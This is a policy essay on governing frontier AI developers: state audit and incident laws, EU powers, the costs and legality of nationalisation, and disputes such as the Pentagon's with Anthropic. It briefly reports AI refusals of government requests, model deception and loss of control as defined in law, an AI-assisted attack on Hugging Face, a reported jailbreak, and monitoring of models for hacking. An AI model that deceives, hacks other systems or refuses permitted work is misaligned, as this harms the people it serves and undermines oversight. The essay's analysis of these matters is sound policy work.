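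The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the strictest audit rule of the three. From January 2028, a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and gets the same fee whatever it finds. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor can report that the company ignored its own safety threshold but has no legal standard for judging whether that threshold was too high.

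California is trying to ensure that good auditors exist. Its SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A second law, AB 1405, allows only state-registered auditors to sell audits of compliance with state AI law, starting in January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

An auditor also isn't fully independent if it can't afford the work without help from the company it is auditing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

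Incident reporting is meant to ensure that the authorities learn of a failure while they can still respond. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI might have argued that a law like this did not require a report.

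European law also requires companies to report serious incidents, but the reports have left gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and a company can't meet a reporting deadline for an incident it hasn't noticed.

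Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to prevent even harms that rule-makers didn't foresee. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, but victims can still sue under older laws. The Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In California, a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can take an audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

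The threat of a lawsuit is limited by what the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $50 billion to society and only $2.5 billion to the company. If the safeguard costs $10 billion, the company has no financial reason to buy it.

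Licensing deals with that problem by requiring permission in advance. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, and the law gives the agency no power to refuse it because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

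The EU's powers are much stronger. Its law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and protect them against cyberattack (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and restrict their sale (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a company for inadequate safeguards, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, roughly 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

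The Commission used the mildest of these powers first. In late August, its AI Office asked developers how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Even the strongest power is weaker than a full licence, because developers do not need approval before each release and an American company that lost the European market could still use the model in its own research.

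### How competition weakens restraint

In February 2026 Anthropic, a company known for caution, dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a case for the change, because if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. But this competitive pressure is also the main objection to leaving development in private hands. Schneier and Sanders argue that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that market incentives co-opted both. Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

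The market version does not adequately address this. The lost customers and lawsuits that Thierer could cite in reply would come only after a company had caused harm, and by then a rival that cuts corners may be well ahead.

Supporters of the regulatory version can cite Anthropic's change as evidence. A binding rule applies to every developer, so a company that obeys it does not fall behind its competitors. But this works only if the companies can't rewrite the rule. The Illinois law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but lets it change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed with only five votes against it, according to the Daily Herald. The European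 duties are firmer because the statute itself sets them.

Supporters of private development also reply that public ownership would not end the race, because states race too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Nationalisation would at best end the race between companies. The Cairo Review warns that mutual insecurity may increase once AI developers are effectively part of a national-security project. A government that feared losing to China could drop a promise to pause for the same reason Anthropic did.

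A public monopoly also has no rival to expose its errors. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and as a separate company it had no reason to keep OpenAI's secrets. If Erwin is right about the weapons tests, the AEC is an example of a state body that hid its mistakes. Competitors see little of each other's internal work, though, so they are unreliable inspectors. An outside auditor with a legal right of access would probably find more, whether the developer was public or private.

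### If AGI is three years away and rules take two

Under the market version, governments on a three-year timeline would only enforce existing law on negligence and computer crime, buy the AI they needed and otherwise leave the companies alone. Cowen's argument would become stronger, because a disorderly takeover could waste one of the three years. Thierer's would become weaker, because learning by trial and error takes time and only works if people can recover from the errors. Companies might release only a few more generations of models before AGI, and a mistake with the last of them might be irreversible.

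For the regulatory version, a two-year delay seems to leave a year to spare. But if "three years away" is a median, AGI could easily come sooner. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, if it hasn't arrived already, is always the same. With a median of three years, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/3)

A rule that takes two years to apply would then have a 37% chance of coming too late. Cutting the delay to one year would reduce that chance to 21%, and cutting it to six months would reduce it to 11%. Forecasters who expect progress to accelerate would assign less probability to the first two years, but the risk of being late would still be substantial.

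Existing laws therefore matter more than better laws that nobody has passed yet. The table assumes that AGI arrives at the end of 2029.

| Rule | Adopted | Applies from | Time in force before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Illinois incident reports and disclosure statements | July 2026 | January 2027 | 3 years |
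| Illinois frameworks and annual audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 2 years |
| California's criteria for verification organisations | September 2026 | January 2028 at the latest | 2 years |
| California's register of auditors | September 2026 | January 2029 | 1 year |
| A new licensing law with a two-year delay | January 2027, if Congress acted at once | January 2029 | 1 year |

A licence that a regulator can refuse is the strongest tool, but it would come last and have the least time to work. The state laws may not survive. Ferguson says the federal government has resisted state action and left the matter to Congress.

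Anyone who accepts both the three-year timeline and the need for binding rules should therefore want something faster than ordinary regulation. Congress could pass a short law that let a regulator immediately halt training or internal use at the few companies that matter, and leave the detailed standards until later. This emergency action would not change who owns the companies, but it would carry the dangers of other emergency powers, including favouritism towards one company, so it would need an expiry date and court review. The slowness of ordinary regulation is not by itself an argument for nationalisation, because a takeover would also need legal authority, money and people to run the companies.

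## Whether a government could take over: law, cost and staff

To take over a frontier developer, the US government would need legal authority, a lot of money and a way to keep the company working afterwards. The law is a serious barrier unless Congress agrees, in which case it is less of one than many people assume. Keeping the staff is probably the hardest part.

### Public use and just compensation

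Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property only for public use and with "just compensation". Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government can take almost any kind of property on these terms, including patents, copyrights and company shares.

The Constitution's public use requirement is a weak limit on government takeovers. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a redevelopment because the city expected it to bring jobs and tax revenue. A court that accepts that reason is unlikely to reject national defence as a public use.

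Just compensation normally means the market value on the day of the taking. In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, so the government pays $200 million and controls the company. The shareholders might argue that anyone else buying the whole company would have paid a premium. They would usually have to argue this after losing their shares, because courts rarely block a lawful taking when the owners can sue for compensation later.

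Porcaro thinks the government might get Anthropic for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought when it listed on the stock market. The government could push a developer's price down by barring it from federal contracts or restricting its exports before buying it. Courts try to ignore any fall in value that the taking itself causes, but that fall would be hard to separate from the effects of ordinary regulation or a general loss of faith in AI shares.

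The government could also take only a copy of the model weights. The developer would be entitled to compensation, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). But the developer would still have its own copy, and the compensation might be far less than the price of the company.

Proposals to take shares without paying for them have a much weaker legal basis. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Takings Clause. Senator Sanders calls his measure a tax, which would not require compensation, so the case would depend on whether judges accepted that a levy on one industry, which companies must pay in shares, is a tax. Ackerman's plan lacks this defence because it proposes outright confiscation.

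### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Takings Clause limits seizures but doesn't authorise them, so federal officials need a statute to carry one out. People who want a takeover often suggest the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I gives the president power over contracts and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.

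A Title I order could make a cloud company run a government training job before its customers' jobs, or make a chipmaker supply a government project before it supplied OpenAI. Neither order would give the government shares in a company. To control how the civilian market distributes a material, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without causing serious disruption. Advanced chips would probably qualify. A trained model would be harder to call scarce, since anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing.

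Title II of the original act gave the government power to requisition property, but Congress let this power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The act therefore no longer gives the president power to seize a company. A manager who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) could help pay a willing seller, but only for something much smaller than Anthropic. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and Anthropic's target valuation was more than 100 times that.

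Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that even the reporting rules in the 2023 order on AI went beyond the Defense Production Act. She thinks the act's text and history suggest that it is meant for shortages of tangible goods, such as the ventilators that General Motors made in 2020, and she objects to using it against crises that have yet to emerge. That objection would apply to a takeover based on a forecast of AGI. However, the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical computer systems, and presidents have stretched the act before. President Biden used it in 2022 to speed up the supply of baby formula, which Mehra also considers an overreach.

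The DPA appears to be in force in early December 2026, but close to expiry. It was previously due to expire on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap budget law that also extended many expiring programmes, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The August draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December. The president was still using the act in October, when he announced $150 million for fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

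Another extension seems likely, because the White House has asked Congress for a stopgap to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). But the act has lapsed before, for most of a year from October 1990, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in late 2025. A few sections are permanent, but the power to issue priority orders expires with the rest of the act.

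A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared emergency or disaster. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0. The emergency requirement would be a small obstacle to a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself.

### Seizure with, without and against Congress

The leading precedent is President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in April 1952. With steelworkers about to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the mills, and the companies sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government still had the power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act, but its lawyers had called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the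 crisis.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result. In a separate opinion, he argued that a president's power to act depends on Congress's position on the action, and courts still use this test.

| Position of Congress | The president's power, in Jackson's scheme | How it might apply to an AI company | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorised the act | At its greatest | Congress passes a law to buy the leading developers | Lawful if the owners receive just compensation |
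| Congress has been silent | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | The president declares an emergency and seizes a developer, and no law bears on the question | Depends on the circumstances, including how real the emergency is |
| Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication | "At its lowest ebb" | The president seizes a developer after Congress has refused him the power | Courts would probably stop him |

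Jackson put Truman in the last category because Congress had already passed laws on how the government could take property, and Truman had not followed them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who seized Anthropic on his own authority today would probably be in the same position, since Congress deliberately let the requisition power lapse. The president's lawyers could reply that Congress was not thinking about AI in 1953 and has not addressed the question since.

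Justice William Douglas also argued that only Congress could authorise a seizure, because a seizure creates a debt to the owners and only Congress can raise the money to pay it. That argument would be harder to avoid now, when the debt could be over a trillion dollars.

A president might be able to use a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force. It lets the president order supplies for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to deliver them. The section applies only to goods that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. A court would also have to accept that a model is an "article" and that a developer's offices or rented computers are a "plant".

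Congress is about to become less friendly to the president. The incoming Democratic majorities have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts and investments, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Some of their members want public ownership of AI but might not want to give this president control of it.

Even an illegal seizure could have lasting effects. The steel companies got their mills back in working order, but if a court took 55 days to rule on the seizure of an AI company, officials could copy its weights in the meantime, and the court could not be sure of recovering every copy.

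### The railways in 1917

The federal takeover of the railways shows how a seizure can work when Congress supports it. In 1916 Congress gave the president power to take over transport systems in wartime. Freight jams were holding up war supplies by the end of 1917, and President Wilson announced on 26 December that the government would run the railways. It took control two days later.

The US government took possession of the railways but left ownership with the shareholders. In March 1918 Congress set the rent for each railway at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government ran the lines as one system, raised wages and freight rates, and handed the railways back in March 1920 after losing more than $1 billion.

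A temporary takeover like that of the railways would avoid the cost of buying an AI company, but the rent would be hard to set. The 1918 formula based rent on past income. The railways had years of steady income, but OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money for most of their existence. The formula might give their shareholders nothing, and a court would be unlikely to call that just compensation for companies that investors value so highly. Returning an AI company after two years would also be harder than returning a railway, because its models would be obsolete and many of its staff might have left.

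### What a purchase would cost

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, according to Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*. That price was above the expected range, so the $1.4 trillion target may now be slightly low. OpenAI is seeking the same valuation in a new funding round, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The table compares these sums with other large programmes. The Manhattan and Apollo figures apply each programme's share of GDP in its most expensive year, about 0.4% and 0.8%, to today's economy.

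| Item | Amount | Share of annual federal spending (about $7 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its target valuation | $1.4 trillion | 20% |
| OpenAI at the valuation it is seeking | $1.4 trillion | 20% |
| US defence budget request for 2027 | $1.45 trillion | 21% |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $725 billion | 10% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | About $250 billion | 3.6% |
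| All federal research and development | About $200 billion a year | 3% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $125 billion | 1.8% |

Buying Anthropic at its target valuation would cost the government $1.4 trillion, a fifth of its annual spending and nearly as much as the whole defence request. If the shareholders won a 30% premium in court, the price would rise to $1.82 trillion, or 26% of annual spending. Borrowing the original $1.4 trillion at 4.5% interest would cost $63 billion a year, almost a third of the federal research budget. Buying both companies would double these figures.

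The purchase price overstates the real cost, because taxpayers would own a company worth roughly what they had paid for it. They would lose only the value that the takeover destroyed, but that could be very large. If half of Anthropic's value disappeared because customers and researchers left, the loss would be $700 billion, more than five times what the Manhattan Project cost in its peak year.

The government could instead start its own project. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project spending the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme at its peak could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing four to five times a year, and at that rate companies would train a model with that much computing power in about 2029, a year or two later than the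 national project.

That estimate looks less impressive now that the four companies in the table plan to spend, in 2026 alone, nearly three times Apollo's peak, though they compete with one another and use many of their computers to serve customers. A government could no longer get far ahead just by spending on the scale of Apollo. It would have to pool computers that private companies already own, and a project that started now would be unlikely to be ready by the end of 2027.

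### What the state would get for its money

Goble, who opposes nationalisation, warns, "Seize the company, and you get the building." The state would also get the weights, the code and the research records, so it could run the company's current models immediately. But a frontier model stays ahead for only a few months, and the state would need researchers to train the next one.

The US government could not force a developer's staff to stay after a takeover, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude. The freedom to quit gives staff considerable power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. If the government took over every leading American developer, researchers would have fewer places to go, but some might still move abroad, start companies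 in other fields or retire.

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. If the government buys the shares at full price, it makes many of its most valuable researchers rich enough to stop working, but if it pays much less, it gives them a grievance. Civil service salaries are also capped at around $200,000, well below what leading AI researchers earn. The government could avoid this cap by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as it did at Los Alamos, where the University of California employed the scientists.

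Security rules might remove more people. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and AI research in the United States depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of the immigrants have since become citizens, but many of them would have relatives abroad, which can slow a clearance application. A top-secret clearance has often taken more than six months in recent years.

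If a fifth of a company's researchers resigned and two fifths of the rest could not get security clearance, only 48% would remain (0.8 × 0.6). The real shares could be much lower or higher. The government could relax the clearance rules, as it did in the Manhattan Project, where Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942, before he became an American citizen. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. People who want a state project mainly to stop espionage would find it hard to accept that risk.

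The loss of staff would matter less if AI systems could do most of the research. A government that took over a company at that stage might need only a small team to run it. Judging by Anthropic's own figures, the company does not appear to have reached that stage, and once it did, the government would have very little time left to act.

The state would also need computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government that bought either developer would mainly get rental contracts instead of machines. A Title I order to the owners would be more useful, but it would take computing power from hospitals, banks and other customers who depend on the same data centres.

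Google DeepMind presents a different problem because it is part of Alphabet, which also owns many of the computers DeepMind uses. The government would have to buy all of Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars, mostly because of products such as search and advertising, or separate the laboratory from it, which could take many months.

### Models the takeover would not reach

Even a successful takeover would leave many capable models outside the government's control. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Its estimate for Chinese models was seven months. Congress could stop American companies from publishing more weights, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded, and American law doesn't bind developers in China.

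A badly managed takeover could use up the lead it was supposed to protect. If the merged American project worked at half speed for its first year while everyone else kept their current pace, it would lose six months of progress. A seven-month lead over China would shrink to one month, and a three-month lead over open-weight models would disappear. The loss might be smaller if slower American progress also slowed China, as Lifland and his co-authors expect. The companies' internal systems may also be further ahead than the ones they release.

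This limit matters most to people who want a takeover to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, because a takeover would gain only a few months.

### The time a takeover would use up

A shorter timeline strengthens the demand for a takeover, but it also means the takeover would use up a larger share of the remaining time. If Congress needs six months to pass a law, and the government then needs a year to give staff security clearances, merge the teams and move the work to secure sites, the takeover would take 18 months. The table compares this with an ordinary regulation that takes two years to apply.

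| AGI arrives in | Share of that time the takeover uses | Time left with the state in full control | Time left with the regulation in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All of it | None | None |
| 2 years | 75% | 6 months | None |
| 3 years | 50% | 18 months | 1 year |
| 5 years | 30% | 3 years 6 months | 3 years |
| 10 years | 15% | 8 years 6 months | 8 years |

On these assumptions, a takeover would be at most six months faster than ordinary regulation. Speed is a decisive reason to prefer a takeover only if AGI arrives between 18 months and two years from now. Anyone who expects AGI later needs to show that ownership would achieve something regulation can't, such as better protection for model weights or government control of a military technology. If AGI arrives much sooner, even a takeover would come too late unless the government could finish it much faster.

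Delay and the loss of staff weaken the case for nationalisation most when the aim is to build AGI quickly. A government that wanted to stop development could order a training run to end on its first day in charge, and it would not matter if the researchers resigned. But a regulator with the power to halt training could do the same without a $1.4 trillion purchase.

Supporters reply that wartime governments have moved much faster than peacetime experience suggests. The army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. The government took control of the railways in two days.

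These examples show that a government can act quickly, but none involved merging unwilling rivals whose staff could easily leave. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists who wanted to beat Germany, and it still took almost three years, which would be too slow if AGI is two years away. Warp Speed bought vaccines from private companies and used DPA orders to get them supplies, so it is a precedent for contracts rather than takeovers. The railways kept running because most staff stayed in their jobs.

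The best reply is that the companies might consent. Consent would remove the constitutional dispute over seizure, and staff would be more likely to stay if leaders they trusted supported the takeover. Consent could also make the takeover much cheaper. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board, so an agreement with the foundation could give officials a say in OpenAI's decisions without buying most of its shares. The directors would still have legal duties to the company, and investors would probably sue if the arrangement caused them ruinous losses.

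No company has so far offered the government anything close to control, and OpenAI's 5% plan would not provide it. The government's stake in Intel, which Trump has suggested as a model, came without a board seat, according to CoinGape. A company's leaders might agree to more if they came to fear their own systems, or if the government threatened them, as the Pentagon did when it raised the DPA in its dispute with Anthropic. Staff might not regard an agreement made under threat as consent, and could still leave.

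## What governments have done without taking ownership

Soon after Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction of a government AGI project, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would probably get the control it wanted without one. They expected officials to choose from many smaller tools, such as monitoring developers, vetting their staff and customers, directing computing power or buying shares. Officials would use stronger tools as their security worries grew, and would nationalise the companies only as a last resort. They called this process soft nationalisation, and sorted the tools into thirteen groups, each ranging from light regulation to near-complete control.

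People who thought nationalisation unlikely gave two main reasons. First, several of the companies that own leading developers were worth more than $1 trillion each and had built their business plans around AI, so a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Second, the government cared mainly about uses that affect national security, such as cyber operations and weapons, and could control those without owning the developers. Critics replied that such obstacles would do little to stop officials who became frightened enough of superintelligence.

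So far the government has not taken over any frontier developer, but it has used a wide range of smaller tools. Its control has not grown steadily, and in the hardest cases it is unclear whether the tools worked.

### The 2023 reporting duties

President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require reports on large computing clusters too, with the threshold set at 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models, so officials could learn about a cluster before anyone had trained a reportable model on it. According to the Cairo Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, then started work on detailed reporting rules.

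Developers could not lawfully refuse to report. But the president had imposed the duties by executive order, so his successor could end them without Congress's approval. No developer seems to have challenged the duties in court before the successor ended them, and judges never decided whether the DPA authorised them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government used much more force against Anthropic, in a dispute that grew out of an ordinary contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous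 warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Amodei accepted that the military, not a private company, makes operational decisions, but he argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's best argument was that commanders need tools they can count on. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes court records of Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. An elected government also has a better claim than a supplier to decide which lawful operations to carry out. But a supplier can normally decline to sell for a purpose it objects to, and the customer can buy from another.

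The Pentagon raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. Instead, on 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Anthropic under two procurement laws that it was a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

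Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first, which rested on a law concerned mainly with adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that the designation violated the First Amendment because officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on a broader law covering "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate a system. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that only the company's conduct mattered. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude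 to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat honest, open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading might let the Pentagon label many other suppliers a risk if it disliked their terms, since software licences commonly restrict what customers may do. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

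On the same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities. However, the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had plenty of other customers. The day before Michael spoke, it completed a stock market listing that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

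### A model the developer held back

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It selected a small group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software to receive access, and offered to help the government defend against the risks. No official had ordered these restrictions.

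Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back makes it harder to argue that releasing a frontier model is purely a company's own business. Organisations left off Anthropic's list had to defend themselves without the model and could appeal only to Anthropic. The Cairo Review argues that by holding the model back, Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control, that some AI capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes a little too far, because a company can think its product is dangerous without thinking that officials would make better decisions about it.

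In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Press reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks and that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was in court at the time defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government will find it hard to carry out a threat to stop buying from Anthropic while it relies on the company's best model.

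### The voluntary review

Mythos also prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already did some testing by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI, Google and Microsoft later joined them. The department published a page announcing that the three had joined, then quickly took it down.

In late May, the White House withdrew an executive order that would have begun to define the government's role in AI model releases. It issued a slightly modified version in June. The final order rules out any licence or compulsory approval. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, during which officials run classified tests. The order also protects developers' confidential information.

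Under the order, a developer can refuse to take part, or release its model even if the tests go badly, and there is no penalty for refusing. Developers may still feel pressure to cooperate. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and continuous consultation about major launches. These executives had just seen the government blacklist Anthropic over a disagreement about contract terms.

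Even if every company takes part, the review comes too late to guard against risks from a model that the developer already uses in its own research. China's check at registration has the same limit. The review's 30 days are also only half the shortest waiting period that Amodei later proposed.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

The voluntary system soon faced a harder case when the government directed Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged ready for general use. Fable 5 was the public version of a more capable model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learnt of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning a way round the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

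Officials gave no public evidence or details. Press reports suggested that Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had warned them about the problem. Amazon was in a good position to notice it, but had conflicting interests because it owns part of Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. The Cairo Review suggests that several agencies were involved, probably including the NSA and the Commerce Department, and that they worked out a process as they went.

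It is not clear which law the government relied on, but it was most likely export control law, because the government had lifted export controls on Anthropic's best models by the time OpenAI's plan for a 5% public stake became known. Export law normally governs what foreigners may receive, so it is an awkward basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use.

The Cairo Review calls the episode the first real test of the emerging system, because the government tried to influence the release of a model that its developer considered ready. Outsiders can't tell whether officials were right about the danger, since they have seen neither the evidence nor a reasoned decision. If officials were wrong, Anthropic had no obvious body to ask for a quick review.

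An unpredictable restriction could also weaken the influence abroad that Washington gets from having the best models. Foreign customers who fear losing access to an American model at short notice have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and keep.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's security incidents, the White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord. Anthropic's was among them, four days after the company had lost its case in Washington. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) sets out its four layers of protection:

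1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This design is sensible for a company that wants to be careful, but no public body can enforce it. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states only that turning its commitments into law might make sense "over time".

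The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could violate antitrust law because it restricts agreements between competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A statute could require the same standards without that risk, because the companies would be following the law instead of making an agreement with each other.

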